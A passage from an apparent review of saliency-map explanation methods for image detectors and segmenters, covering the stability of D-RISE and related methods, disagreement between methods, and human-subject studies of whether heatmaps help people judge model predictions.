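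Reducing this error takes a lot of computing time for a detector. Halving the error of D-RISE's usual 5,000 masks would require 20,000 masks. At the speeds given earlier, that would take nearly 5 minutes per image with YOLOv3 and more than 11 with Faster R-CNN. Petsiuk and colleagues chose their settings heuristically, to balance computing time against how the maps looked.

Measurements from weather models fit the rule well. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining such models, compared RISE maps made with separate sets of masks. The average correlation between them was 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. If the random part of the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, a correlation of r becomes

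kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

with k times as many masks. Starting from 0.06, the formula predicts 0.67 for 32 times as many masks, almost exactly the measured value. Another fourfold increase should raise the correlation to about 0.89.

*GeoXplain* also reports a self-correlation that reaches 1.00 at 1,024 masks, probably because the measure compares each map with the final map of the same run. A map can therefore appear stable even though a second run would produce a noticeably different one.

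In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number for ResNet-50. They counted the maps as converged for only 389 images. But they set the convergence threshold at the most common distance between maps of the same 1,000 images, so many images were bound to exceed it. The result is better evidence that convergence varies greatly between images than that RISE fails to converge on 61% of them.

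The saliency map for one picture of goldfish didn't converge when the masks left half the image visible on average, but it did when they left only a tenth visible. Perhaps half the picture nearly always showed enough goldfish for the model to answer confidently, so the masks made little difference to the score and random error dominated the map.

None of the detector studies covered here reports comparing repeated D-RISE runs. The nearest evidence is in *D-CRISP*, where Andres and Del Ser cut the number of masks from 5,000 to 500 for YOLOv8 on COCO. This makes the random error about 3.2 times as large, by the square-root rule. D-MFPP and D-CLOSE hide superpixels, and D-CRISP mixes superpixel masks with random ones (25% random in this experiment).

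| Method | Pointing game, 5,000 masks | Pointing game, 500 masks | Insertion, 5,000 masks | Insertion, 500 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.911 | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.802 |
| D-MFPP | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| D-CLOSE | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
| D-CRISP | 0.974 | 0.915 | 0.859 | 0.850 |

With 500 masks, the highest point of D-RISE's saliency map falls outside the object about a quarter of the time, yet the share of saliency inside the bounding box hardly changed (13.211% and 13.215%). The total saliency on an object such as a tap is therefore more reliable than the position of the highest point, because random errors largely cancel over a whole region, while a single noisy pixel can become the highest point.

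Even 5,000 masks may be too few for D-RISE's usual grid of 16 by 16 cells. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found that RISE maps of classifiers settled quickly with grids coarser than about 6 by 6, but were noisy with grids finer than 12 by 12 unless RISE used more than 10,000 masks. This limit has not been tested for detectors.

### Settings

Using more masks can't remove differences caused by the method's settings. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied these differences on a segmenter that maps floods in satellite radar images. They covered one patch at a time and recorded the average change in the predicted probability of water over the area being explained. They counted a patch as helpful to the model if covering it lowered this probability, and as misleading if covering it raised the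 probability. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five ways of replacing the hidden values, including the image's lowest value, the average of the background class and a random shuffle of the patch's own pixels. Different choices produced ambiguous and even contradictory explanation maps.

The choice of fill value is a particular problem for radar images because radar values have a physical meaning. Calm water usually looks dark on radar. If the fill is the lowest value, a covered patch of flood may still look like water, so the probability barely drops and the patch seems unimportant. If the fill is the average value of dry land, the patch no longer looks like water and now seems essential. The two resulting maps measure different things, although both are presented as the importance of that patch.

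Brunke and colleagues saw similar effects with a classifier. Changing the fill made RISE highlight more or fewer people in one picture, and either a bird's left wing or its feet in another. They used only pictures whose maps had converged, so that chance could not explain the differences.

How a method divides the image also affects its explanations of detectors. When YOLOv8 detected a person's reflection in a mirror, the superpixel methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, although the person filled less than about 30% of it. D-RISE focused more on the head. Andres and Del Ser consider D-RISE's map more meaningful, but they didn't test whether the detector used the rest of the mirror.

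Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated the settings of masking methods from the formulas that turn the model's outputs into importance scores. They compared over 300 combinations on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images. They scored each combination by the area under the curve when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher scores are better. One of the formulas, PDA, uses the average drop in the prediction when a segment is hidden.

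| How the image is divided and scored | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one score per segment | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Square grid, smoothed score per pixel | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Superpixels, one score per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, smoothed score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Within a row, changing the formula shifts the score by at most 1.4 points. Using superpixels and smoothing, the change from the first row to the last, adds 2.7 to 3.8 points. A comparison of LIME and RISE as originally released may therefore mostly reflect their different ways of dividing an image.

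The choice of masks mattered even more. With thousands of masks, SHAP's formula scored 24.0 with random masks but only 18.8 with a scheme similar to SHAP's default, which starts with masks that hide very few or nearly all segments. The formula did matter when there were few masks. With 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8, while PDA and RISE scored 16.0, probably because LIME and SHAP have to estimate about 50 numbers from 50 results, which leaves no extra results to average out the noise. These scores measure faithfulness by deletion, so they don't show how much the maps changed.

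For gradient methods, the choice of layer matters too, as Vinogradova and colleagues' heatmaps of a segmenter showed.

### Disagreement between methods

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem", in which different methods explain the same prediction differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

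A rank correlation of 0.5 is quite low. If one method ranks the parts of a bicycle picture as handlebars, front wheel, back wheel, road and sky, and another ranks them as back wheel, front wheel, handlebars, sky and road, the correlation is 0.5, although the methods disagree about the most important part. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also reports that practitioners in the same study could not reliably resolve such disagreements.

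More recent image studies also find disagreement. Somani and Prasad's 2025 comparison on photographs, described earlier, often found an overlap below 0.4 between Grad-CAM and LIME. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined classifiers for malaria diagnosis, mapped the pixels on which two methods differed by more than a threshold. Disagreement covered much more of the image with a low threshold than with a high one, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on how researchers measure it. The paper calls disagreement above the high threshold statistically significant, but that threshold is based on a map's average, which is not a significance test.

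Two methods can also disagree because they explain different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends four steps before calling a disagreement real:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score pieces of the same size.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
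4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

Comparisons of explanation methods on detectors often fail because the methods explain different outputs. D-RISE explains the whole detection, while Grad-CAM usually explains only the class. If D-RISE marks the edges of a bus and Grad-CAM marks its front, the edges may determine the box and the front may determine the class. ODAM could help check this because it can explain one box coordinate at a time.

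Explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, as Schlegel and Hänsch note in their account of Krishna and colleagues' work, so agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. For example, two masking methods that fill hidden areas with the same grey may share an error.

### What stability is worth

A program that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing about the model. D-CRISP draws its random masks once and reuses them for every image, which saves time and makes that part of the result repeatable. Reusing the masks has a similar weakness, because the random error remains and repeating the calculation with the same masks can't reveal it. *EvalAttAI* (2023) makes the general point that consistent maps don't show how important the highlighted pixels are to the model.

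A difference between two maps counts more or less against a method depending on what changed. If the image, model and settings are all the same, the difference must be error, because the model's computation can't have changed. If the fill or patch size changed, both maps may be correct, because they measure the model's response to different perturbations. If the image changed, the model may have used different evidence, and a faithful map should show that.

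Arun and colleagues found low agreement between explanations for retrained copies of the same X-ray classifier, but this too may partly reflect real differences between the copies. The theorem on correlated features shows that a ranking that stays the same across copies must sometimes be wrong about one of them.

Covering the highlighted parts of an image can often settle whether a change in the explanation map was justified. Suppose a detector finds the same pedestrian in two consecutive video frames, but the map highlights the head in the first frame and the feet in the second. A developer can cover the head and the feet separately in each frame. The change was justified if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame only when the head is covered, and in the second only when the feet are covered. If covering the head ends the detection in both frames and covering the feet never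 does, the second map was wrong.

### Averaging, combining and repeating

The most common way to stabilize saliency maps is to average them over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. For lesion segmentation, *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes the averaged output as more stable. But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) acknowledges that the speckle this removes may encode real features of the model. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats smoothing as a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

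Too much noise can also make maps less stable. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (2023) uses classifiers' saliency maps to create training labels for segmenters. In its experiments, mIoU fell once the noise level exceeded 0.20, and the maps became unstable at 50%.

Grouping pixels into superpixels instead averages scores within a single map. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) reports considerably better stability for gradient maps that score superpixels. Averaging 100 pixels with independent errors would reduce the random error tenfold, though neighbouring pixels rarely have fully independent errors. However, a superpixel containing both a tap and the wall behind it gets only one score.

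*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) trains classifiers on deliberately altered images and smooths their feature maps to make gradient maps more stable. The experiments used convolutional networks and medium-sized image datasets, and it is unknown whether the benefit extends to masking methods. The method also can't stabilise the maps of a detector already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

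Other researchers combine several methods. On segmenters, Sakib and colleagues' mixture of gradients and masking was much more stable than masking alone but somewhat less faithful by their deletion measure. Hryniewska-Guzik, Longo and Biecek (2024), in *CNN-based Explanation Ensembling for Dataset, Representation and Explanations Evaluation*, trained a second network to combine several maps of a classifier and report better localisation and faithfulness than the individual maps achieve. However, they trained this network to reproduce human outlines of the objects, which directly rewards localisation, and the combined map may add parts of the object that the classifier never used.

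With random masks, a developer can report the uncertainty without extra detector runs by saving five batches of 1,000 masks instead of one batch of 5,000. The average of the five maps is the same as the map from the single batch. The detector studies described here don't use this method. If the difference between a wheel and the sky is 0.17, 0.22, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.18 in the five batches, the average is 0.20 and the standard error is about 0.013, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the brightest spot instead moves from the tap to the basin between batches, the developer needs more masks before drawing conclusions about either.

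## Experiments with people

To test whether explanations are useful to people, different experiments have measured which explanations people prefer, how well people can predict a model's output or spot its errors, or how well they perform a task with the model's help. Most of these experiments used image classifiers. The few that used detectors or segmenters mostly measured preferences.

### Which explanations people like

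Petsiuk and colleagues showed people D-RISE maps from two detectors, YOLOv3 and its smaller version YOLOv3-Tiny, which had mAPs of 55.3 and 33.1 on COCO. They chose 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so that participants couldn't tell from the detections which detector was better. For each object, five people compared the two maps and rated how much better one was than the other. Participants preferred the YOLOv3 maps 50.2% of the time and the YOLOv3-Tiny maps 27.4% of the time, which leaves about 22% undecided.

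The paper calls these figures shares of users, but they must be shares of responses, because 32 crowd workers took part and 27.4% of 32 isn't a whole number. Each worker gave about 38 responses on average, so a few people who strongly preferred tidy maps could have shifted the result.

Participants in this experiment only judged the maps, and people who can't run the detector can judge only whether a map looks sensible. The experiment didn't measure understanding, because nobody had to predict what either detector would do with another picture, or performance, because participants had no other task and no mistakes to catch. A box painted over the object might have won more votes than either detector's map, which would have been easy to check by including one.

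Surgeons who rated explanations for a segmenter liked saliency maps least. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a segmenter that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons all saw the same outlined still image, along with five possible additions in random order. They rated each addition on five statements, such as that it was satisfying or that it showed how accurate the prediction was.

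| Addition to the outlines | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Certainty map (colours show how sure the model is at each point) | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map scored significantly lower than the two certainty displays, but its differences from the other two options could be due to chance. When the surgeons ranked the options, they didn't place it significantly above the outlines alone. One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

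However, Khan and colleagues drew these displays in PowerPoint and an image editor with invented values, so the survey tested the idea of a saliency map and not any particular method. A surgeon also complained that the drawn saliency map concentrated on obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous, but a computed map of the same segmenter might have looked quite different. The survey didn't measure performance. Other studies that the paper cites suggest that certainty displays may help surgeons in simulated operations, but those findings don't concern saliency maps.

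### Predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured people's understanding of a classifier by asking them to predict its answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's answer and a heatmap, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can give the answer away. For example, a method that wrote the answer in the corner of every image would let people predict perfectly without teaching them anything about the classifier.

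One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking areas, which a program computed from the image without using the classifier. Each person took part in only one condition. The researchers recruited 1,150 crowd workers, and the three main experiments included 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 per condition.

In the first experiment, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. Half of the classifier's answers about dogs and foxes were wrong, so people who relied on their own knowledge of animals would have predicted its answers badly.

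The score is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. In the husky experiment, for example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% over the three rounds and people without maps averaged 61.6%, so the score is 1.34.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
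| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak because the maps computed without the classifier lowered accuracy only slightly for the huskies and raised it slightly for the leaves.

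They explain the result for the foxes by arguing that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks the ears of both species, people learn that ears matter, but not whether the classifier looks for a pointed tip or a broad base. They compared the highlighted parts of each pair of classes using a program that imitates human judgements of similarity, and found that heatmaps helped less when those parts looked more alike. The comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways, but the explanation fits the results well.

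Deletion scores did not predict which heatmaps would help people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. People may be unable to use a more faithful map, or deletion scores may be a poor measure of faithfulness, and there are good reasons to suspect the second.

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. He then developed methods that also show what a network has recognised in the highlighted area.

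### Spotting wrong predictions

Predicting a model's behavior matters mostly to researchers and developers, while users more often need to decide whether to believe a single output. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people do this, in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that are interpretable by design: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree) and BagNet (which adds up evidence from small regions of the image).

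In one task, people saw a bird photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage trust. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so participants might have believed most predictions anyway. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. The small gap between belief in right and wrong predictions is stronger evidence. With Grad-CAM, it was only 5 percentage points. For everyday objects the gap was larger, at about 16 points (70.8%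 against 55.2%), but people still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

ProtoPNet had the widest gap for birds, about 20 points, which is some support for interpretable designs. ProtoTree had the narrowest. People's ratings of how well its prototypes matched the image also had almost no correlation with the model's own similarity scores (0.06). These results may underrate the prototype models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the tests hid the strength of each match, which the models rely on, and asked people to rate vague concepts more finely than they reliably can.

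In a second task, people saw four candidate species side by side, each with its own heatmap but no name, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they could still identify the classifier's answer 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people information about which answer the classifier had chosen, but almost none about whether that answer was correct.

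Participants still liked having explanations. At the end, they said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. The explanations had not improved anyone's decisions by that much, so these answers reflect personal preference.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested heatmaps with everyday objects and dog breeds. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people working with the classifier and its heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The heatmaps may not have caused this, because people who know little about dogs might also make results worse by overruling a good classifier without any heatmap. Both this study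 and the one by Kim and colleagues found that automatic scores, including measures of overlap with the object, had little relation to how people performed.

People did better when the fault affected a whole model. In two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, participants decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reports that those who saw heatmaps were more willing to recommend a sound classifier and less willing to recommend a biased one, though they didn't fully reject it. For other faults, such as mislabelled training images or reset weights, participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge by the predicted labels.

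### Doing the task itself

Müller reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect what people can do. She separates AI-focused tasks from image-focused ones. In an AI-focused task, people answer a question about the model, such as whether a tumour classifier relies on a hospital tag. In an image-focused task, they answer a question about the image, such as whether a scan contains a tumour.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. About 26 found a benefit, 14 found a harmful effect and 33 found no effect in at least one comparison. Many studies appear in more than one of these counts, so the counts are not success rates. The review set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

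The two kinds of task gave different results. In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps often helped, most consistently when people had to detect a bias. They helped mainly when the model was wrong, because people could see from a map that the model had relied on the background. The maps did not help people understand why a model confuses two similar classes, which is consistent with the fox experiment.

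In image-focused tasks, saliency maps rarely improved classification. Everyday objects were too easy to classify for the maps to make much difference, but the maps didn't help with harder images either. People estimating age from a face did no better with heatmaps, probably because they already knew where to look and couldn't translate wrinkles into a specific age. Saliency maps didn't make specialists more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines, and they usually didn't help in medical classification.

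In one medical study that Müller describes, heatmaps raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy when the disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients. A heatmap always has a brightest area, and a doctor who expects to find something may treat that area as a sign of disease.

Two image-focused tasks were exceptions. In one, heatmaps given as feedback helped people learn to tell similar categories apart, and the benefit remained in a later test. In the other, one type of saliency map helped chess players choose moves, while two others made their play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

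Explanations should also help users notice when a model is consistently wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Several hundred hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, some of which came with predictions from deliberately biased models. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Image explanations did little to prevent this. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points when they accompanied the predictions, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

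Senoner and colleagues reported a better result in 2024, after Müller had finished her search. They had factory workers check electronic products for defects and radiologists look for lesions in chest X-rays. In each experiment, one group saw only the model's score, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. Both workers and radiologists were more accurate with the heatmap. Because the comparison group also saw the model's score, AI assistance alone can't explain the gain.

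Participants had to use the heatmaps differently in the two studies. A worker who sees a bright patch on a circuit board can look at that spot and decide whether there is a scratch. A clinician can also look at the highlighted part of an X-ray, but the biased model's fault was in how it reached its answer. The clinician would have had to judge that the highlighted area was the wrong one to use, and then discount the prediction.

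### Confidence without accuracy

Most experiments show people the prediction and the explanation together. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them one after the other to see the effect of each separately. In their experiment, 27 students solved picture puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone. They could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a short text written by a language model.

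| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The 0.2-point increase in confidence is small but statistically significant. These figures combine heatmaps and texts, so they don't establish that heatmaps alone made people more confident.

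In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Students without AI averaged 24.6%. Of the other four groups, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw either a heatmap, a text or the probabilities for each option. These four groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no two of them differed significantly. Nearly all of the measured improvement came from the AI's answer alone, although with 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the added information.

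Students rated the probabilities (4.42) clearer than the explanations, whether heatmaps (3.43) or texts (3.50). Those who saw the probabilities also recovered most often from a wrong AI answer, in 37.5% of cases, although this advantage could be due to chance. Like the surgeons, these students seem to have found information about the model's confidence easier to use.

Heatmaps were unlikely to help with these puzzles. Solving one requires finding a rule that connects eight panels, and a student who knows which panel affected the AI's answer still has to work out the rule. The heatmaps, which were occlusion maps, also showed only how much the AI's score changed when an area was covered, not whether it rose or fell, so an area that supported the AI's answer looked the same as one that counted against it.

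### The few trials with detectors and segmenters

Müller lists one experiment with maps made for an object detector, run by Zhao and Chan, who developed ODAM. Participants had to predict the model's output, and they did better with maps designed for detection than with standard saliency maps. This is useful evidence that a map should explain one detection at a time, but it doesn't show whether people who already have the boxes also need a map.

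Müller excluded other trials in which people searched images for a target because they didn't separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of the AI's prediction. Suppose radiologists find 70% of fractures on their own and 80% with a model's prediction and a heatmap. The 10-point gain might come entirely from the prediction, and testing this would require a third group that sees the prediction without the heatmap.

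For a detector, even that group isn't enough. In the factory experiment, the heatmap showed workers where to look, which a single quality score couldn't do but a detector's box or a segmenter's outline already does. The gains that Senoner and colleagues report may therefore come largely from showing people a location, and a heatmap would have to add something to the box to be worth the extra time. It might do so when the box is much larger than the defect, or when the evidence lies outside the box, as with the tap above the sink. None of the experiments described here tested either case.

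### Why heatmaps help in some tasks and mislead in others

According to Müller, the results are mixed because some tasks depend on knowing where something is and others don't. Research on visual inspection has long shown that highlighting the right place improves people's performance, while highlighting the wrong place makes them miss real targets and report ones that aren't there. Heatmaps seem to work the same way. They help a worker find a scratch or a developer notice a watermark, because they can check the marked place for themselves.

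People who can't check a prediction themselves have to judge it from the heatmap, which is a poor sign of whether the model is right. A heatmap that highlights the bird looks reasonable even when the model has named the wrong species. Müller describes studies in which people took a highlight on informative parts of an image to mean that the prediction was correct. In one, heatmaps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In another, well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with predictions whether or not the predictions were correct. Choosing explanation methods for their agreement with human outlines may therefore increase over-reliance on the model.

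Over-reliance can also look like a benefit. Suppose someone checking detections without heatmaps accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Heatmaps make the checker more trusting, raising these figures to 90% and 50%. The checker is no better at telling right from wrong, but makes more correct decisions if more than half of the detections are right.

| Right detections out of 100 | Correct decisions without heatmaps | Correct decisions with heatmaps |
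|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 82 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 64 | 58 |

The 6 points that the heatmaps seem to add with a good detector could also have come from a notice telling people to trust the detector more. So it matters whether an experiment reports results for right and wrong outputs separately and whether it includes maps that carry no information. In some of the studies that Müller reviewed, people given distorted or deliberately uninformative maps also did better than the AI alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to the real maps. In others, distorting the maps made surprisingly little difference to people's performance.

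People also sometimes worked more slowly with heatmaps, and both developers and laypeople reported that using them took effort. A small gain in accuracy might not be worth the delay for a radiologist with a long list of scans, or a driver with less than a second to react.

A fair trial of a detector's explanations would compare people who see only the boxes with people who also see confidence scores, heatmaps, or sham heatmaps that only brighten the middle of each box. It would include false detections and missed objects in realistic proportions, and count separately how often people accepted the false detections and how often they found the missed objects.
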